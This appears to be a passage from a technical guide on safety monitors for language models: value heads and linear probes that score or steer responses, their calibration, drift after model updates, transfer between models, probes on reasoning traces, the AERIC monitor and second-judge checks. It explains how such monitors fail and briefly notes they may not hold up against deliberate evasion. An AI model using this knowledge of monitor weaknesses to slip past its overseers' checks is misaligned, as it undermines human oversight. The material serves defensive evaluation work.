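The head estimates how often the base model's responses would end safely without steering. In a steered system, the decoder keeps rejecting bad tokens, so more responses end safely. When Einbinder and colleagues filtered HH-RLHF responses at the 45% limit on unnecessary interventions, the safe share rose from 84% to 93.5%. A perfectly calibrated head would therefore average 0.84 at the prompt, and its estimates would look almost 0.1 too low when compared with the steered responses.

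This pessimism does no harm when the developer has set the filter's threshold on base-model responses. But if the system also uses the same score to decide when to stop and refuse, it will abandon responses that the filter could still have made safe.

The score is less reliable on prefixes that the base model rarely writes, and it is more likely to be too high there because the decoder tends to pick tokens that the head overrates. Steering can hide this error by also making the rest of the response safer. Suppose the average score on some steered prefixes is 0.85, and 85% of the steered responses end safely. The head looks well calibrated, but perhaps only 70% would have ended safely if the base model had finished the same prefixes without steering.

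A developer can separate the two effects by taking a few hundred prefixes from steered responses and continuing each one several times with steering off and several times with it on. The continuations with steering off test the head's accuracy. The difference between the two sets shows how much the later steering helps.

### Retraining on steered responses

If the developer labels steered prefixes with rollouts from the base model, the head still estimates the same value, but over a wider range of text. Giving each prefix the outcome label of its steered response is easier, but it trains the head to estimate the chance of a safe ending *with steering on*.

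If the head's estimates were exact, retraining it on the decoder's outputs could be an improvement, because the decoder would no longer reject tokens from which it can easily recover. But the retrained head would also depend on the decoder's settings. Suppose that at some prefix, the tokens that lead to a safe ending have only 5% of the next-token probability, and that the head identifies them perfectly. With 40 draws, the decoder finds one 87% of the time, so the retrained head would score this prefix 0.87 instead of 0.05. If the operator later cuts the number of draws to eight to save time, the chance falls to 34%, but the score stays at 0.87.

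Steered responses also contain few of the tokens the filter rejects, so a head trained only on these responses gets few examples of what it most needs to recognise. It makes sense to keep base-model responses in the training data and to add rollouts from rejected tokens.

Developers should also recalibrate the threshold on responses that the base model writes with the filter off, for instance by rerunning a sample of recent prompts offline. Apart from fallbacks, every response written with the filter on has a lowest score at or above the current threshold. A developer who recalibrated on those responses would find almost no interventions on safe text and raise the threshold, and would raise it again with each recalibration.

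### SingProbe in free generation

Most tests of detectors use responses from a dataset. Ant Group also tested SingProbe on responses that its base models generated, using prompts from HarmBench, WildGuard and XSTest. HarmBench consists of harmful requests, and XSTest includes harmless questions that sound dangerous. The table compares the average F1 scores with those from the earlier tests on dataset responses. The earlier tests cover eight datasets, so the two columns are only roughly comparable.

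| Base model | F1, fixed responses | F1, free generation | Accuracy, free generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ling-3.0-flash | 0.873 | 0.645 | 0.964 |
| Ling-3.0-tiny | 0.851 | 0.473 | 0.809 |

The fixed tests gave little warning of how much worse the probe would do on the smaller model.

Ant Group attributes the low F1 scores largely to the small number of unsafe responses, and such scarcity does lower F1. A detector that catches 90% of unsafe responses and wrongly flags 2% of safe ones has an F1 of 0.94 if half the responses are unsafe, 0.71 if 3% are and 0.46 if 1% are, because false alarms come to outnumber correct flags. The scores also depend on very few cases. On XSTest with Ling-3.0-flash, the published figures fit a test of about 1,340 responses in which SingProbe correctly flagged 10 and made 17 errors. If two of those errors were missed unsafe responses, catching them would have raised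 F1 from 0.54 to 0.62.

But the scarcity of unsafe responses doesn't explain SingProbe's results for Ling-3.0-tiny. On HarmBench, at least a quarter of that model's responses counted as unsafe, yet SingProbe's F1 was only 0.66. Its accuracy was 74%, while the three other detectors scored 80% to 82%. With Ling-3.0-flash, though, SingProbe had the highest average F1 of the four detectors.

On five sets of mostly harmless questions, including school mathematics and programming tasks, the probes flagged 0.04% of freely written responses for the smaller model and 0.01% for the larger one. A false-alarm rate measured on such questions is evidently a poor guide to the rate on borderline ones.

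No one had labelled the new responses, so Ant Group compared each detector with the majority verdict of the other three, which kept it from voting on its own reference. However, if SingProbe alone recognises a harmful response, the test counts that as a false alarm, and if all the detectors miss one, the test counts their verdicts as correct. Each detector also has a slightly different reference, so small differences between their scores mean little.

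Human labels on live responses would be better, but a simple random sample would contain few unsafe ones. Suppose that a head raises 2,000 alarms in 100,000 responses. Reviewers check 300 of the alarms and find 150 unsafe responses, then check 700 of the other responses and find 2. That suggests about 1,000 unsafe responses among the alarms and 280 among the rest, so the head catches about 78% of the unsafe responses. But the sample contains only two misses, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 50% to 97%. For the same effort, reviewers would probably find more misses by checking more of the responses that came close to raising an alarm.

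### After an update to the base model

A head is trained on one model's hidden states, and fine-tuning can change those states. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) tested this with linear probes on Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The probes used the hidden state at the last token of the prompt to detect harmful requests, personal data and two other properties. Duan updated the models without changing the probes, and counted how often a probe's AUC fell by at least 0.05.

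Quantization, which stores the model's weights with fewer bits, caused such a drop in only 1% to 3% of cases. Fine-tuning with LoRA (which trains small additions to the weights) or its variants caused one in 43% to 54%. In a small additional test, probes that read responses lost more AUC than those that read prompts (0.082 against 0.030), which is a bad sign for value heads, which also read responses.

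The updated models usually retained the information. New probes trained on them typically recovered 98% of the lost accuracy. Duan also ran the same unlabelled text through the old and new models and fitted a map from the new hidden states back to the old ones. The old probes then passed the repair test in all 111 cases that needed repair, though passing only required regaining half of the lost AUC.

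AUC doesn't depend on the threshold, so it can stay the same despite a serious problem. If every hidden state moves by the same vector d, every logit from a linear probe with weights a changes by a·d. The responses keep the same order, so AUC doesn't change, but many of them may cross the threshold. For normally distributed scores, an upward shift of 1.3 standard deviations raises the false-alarm rate from 1% to 15%.

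Such shifts happen. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set prompt probes to flag 1% of harmless prompts and then updated the underlying models. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in 10 of the 18 main comparisons and fell by at least half in one. In the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, yet AUC never changed by more than 0.0058. Across the layers tested in the first phase of the study, a rule based on AUC caught only 2% of the cases in which the false-alarm rate had doubled or halved. Estimating the new rate from the scores of stored harmless prompts caught 92% of these cases and correctly cleared 90% of the others.

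Resetting the threshold on harmless prompts brought the false-alarm rate back to within a few per cent of its target in the first nine comparisons. Mapping the hidden states back was less reliable: the rate was still off by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 tests with one mapping method, and in 13 with the other. A developer who repairs a head by mapping should therefore still reset the threshold afterwards.

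An update can change the value itself, so a value head can be wrong even with a perfect map between the old and new hidden states. Suppose that fine-tuning makes a model less likely to refuse, and the value of a prompt falls from 0.95 to 0.60. The old head, reading perfectly mapped states, would still give 0.95. Rescoring stored text would not reveal the error, so the developer has to sample new responses from the updated model, have the judge label them and compare the labels with the head's scores. Operators should investigate a sudden drop in interventions as well as a rise, since the head may have stopped detecting danger.

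### Transfer between models

It is safest to train a separate head for each model. Ant Group released a separate version of SingProbe for each of 29 open models, which range from 0.6 to 753 billion parameters. Even GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, which have the same number of parameters, have different probes. Average F1 on fixed responses ranged from 0.833 to 0.873, so the training method works well across models even though the weights are specific to each one.

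Closely related models can sometimes share a probe. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) applied response probes trained on instruction-tuned models to the base models they were tuned from. The AUC was 0.717 for Mistral and 0.700 for Llama, better than guessing but too low to rely on. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) moved probes in the other direction, from base models to their successors. Shire and Kim report that these probes seemed reusable judging by AUC, but on distilled models (trained on a stronger model's outputs) the probes flagged more harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

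*Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* found that probe weights have almost nothing in common across model families, with cosine similarities below 0.02 between probes for Mistral, Llama, Qwen3 and Gemma-4. This is about what chance would give, since two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of around 1/√4096 = 0.016. The low similarity doesn't mean that the models represent safety differently, because each model's coordinates are arbitrary.

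*Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026) therefore aligns the models first, using unlabelled neutral text. A simple type of probe with no settings to tune transferred best, although transfer was worse for sycophancy and for malicious instructions hidden in long inputs. These probes only read the hidden states, and preliminary experiments that wrote the aligned states or weights back into the model did not meet the criteria set in advance. Successful monitoring is therefore no evidence that a transferred head can steer the model.

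These tests cover only ordinary updates and use, so a head that passes them may still fail against someone who tries to evade it.

### Responses that include reasoning

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before their answer. In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, Chan, Yong and Bach (2025) tested whether hidden states from the reasoning predict the safety of the answer. They gave harmful requests to open models whose fine-tuning on mathematics and science had weakened their refusals. They applied a linear probe to the last layer's hidden state at the end of a sentence of reasoning.

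With the model s1.1-7B and requests from StrongReject, the probe had an F1 score of 69 at identifying safe answers. The best text-based monitor scored 52, and random guessing that matched the frequency of safe answers scored 27. The model's reasoning could make its answer seem safer or less safe than it was. In one example, the model noted that a request was illegal and then answered it anyway. On two DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, the probe also had a higher F1 than the text classifiers, but the best of those classifiers matched or beat it on a measure that doesn't depend on a threshold.

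The probe's F1 rose from about 50 before any reasoning to between 75 and 80 at the end, and Chan and colleagues judge that reliable prediction requires about half of the reasoning. The score of 50 is a prompt-only baseline, so the request alone explains a good part of the result, and the reasoning adds a good deal more. The study covers only refusals by models with weakened safety training, so the figures may not carry over to models that usually refuse.

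The developer also has to decide whether the outcome label covers the reasoning or only the answer. *Contrastive Reasoning Alignment* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes models that write harmful reasoning and then refuse. Such a response is unsafe if users can see the reasoning, but it may be safe if they can't, in which case a good value head should give the reasoning a high score. The paper also plots the hidden states at the end of the reasoning for two models, and safe and unsafe reasoning form clearly separate groups. A detector trained on that difference would raise false alarms whenever the model thinks through a harmful request before refusing it.

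For agents, which act by calling tools, the prediction target is the next action. *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action* (Fomin, David and LeVi) reports three negative results on whether internal readings predict a harmful action before the model takes it. The alternative explanation, given in the title, is that the readings reflect the situation the model is in, which resembles the prompt effect in tests of value heads.

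Long responses also give noise more chances to cause a false alarm. If the chance is 1% in every 100 tokens, it is 3% over 300 tokens but 55% over 8,000, the longest reasoning that Chan and colleagues allowed. A threshold set on short answers is therefore too high for long reasoning, even if the head is equally accurate on both.

### AERIC and gradual harm

Some harmful responses never contain an obviously harmful sentence. Advice may stay polite and reasonable while drifting towards something dangerous. *AERIC* monitors this kind of text with three linear heads, which have only 387 trained weights between them. (A fixed projection that first reduces the hidden state to 128 numbers takes up far more storage.) The first head estimates whether harm will begin within a short distance, the second looks for signs of a safe or supportive continuation, and the third measures how far the state has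 moved from the prompt in an unsafe direction. The combined score is

g = hazard − α × support + β × drift,

where a high score means risk. The monitor smooths it by adding 30% of the new score to 70% of the previous average.

The training data contain mostly explicit harm, so tests on implicit harm show how well the heads transfer. With Qwen3-8B, the heads reached an AUC of 0.714 on DiaSafety, a set of conversations, and 0.858 on a set of harmful advice. Qwen3Guard-Stream-4B scored 0.683 and 0.822, and the confidence intervals overlap. On the advice set, the hazard head alone reached 0.687, and adding the support head raised it to 0.843. This suggests that a monitor for sensitive conversations needs examples of good answers as well as harmful ones.

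These AUCs come from the smoothed score at the end of the response, so they don't show that the monitor gives early warning. A separate test counted alarms during the first 64 tokens of answers to harmful requests. On HarmBench with Qwen3-8B, the monitor raised an alarm on 64% of requests, and on 57.5% within the first eight tokens. The test didn't check whether the answers were harmful, so an alarm on a refusal counted as a success. The quick alarms may largely be reactions to the request.

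*AERIC* used a threshold that allowed alarms on at most 10% of safe examples from the training source. An operator whose users have long personal conversations would need to measure that rate again on those conversations. The operator should also label whole conversations, because a judge that sees one reply at a time can miss gradual harm, and a head trained on its labels would learn to miss it too.

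### Using a second judge

A judge that labelled the training data will overstate the safety gain if the head has learned its mistakes. Suppose that 160 of 1,000 base-model responses are unsafe and that the judge misses 32 of them, all of one kind. A head trained on its labels will learn to pass that kind. If the filter then fixes 70% of the other 128, about 38 of those remain:

| | Unsafe without steering | Unsafe with steering | Reduction |
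|---|---|---|---|
| According to the judge | 128 | 38 | 70% |
| In fact | 160 | 70 | 56% |

The real result is worse if some replacements are also of the kind the judge misses. Stronger steering makes this more likely, because the decoder selects more strongly for text that the head scores highly. A gap between two judges that widens with stronger steering is therefore a warning sign.

The second judge should come from a different model family and label both steered and unsteered responses. Its absolute rates may differ from the first judge's simply because it is stricter, so the important comparison is how much steering improves safety according to each.

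Two models can still miss the same problems, so people should also check some of the responses. They need to compare only the responses that steering changed, since identical pairs can't affect the difference. They should see the two responses in each pair in random order, without knowing which came from the steered decoder. If the developer then retrains the head on these labels, the next test needs new ones.
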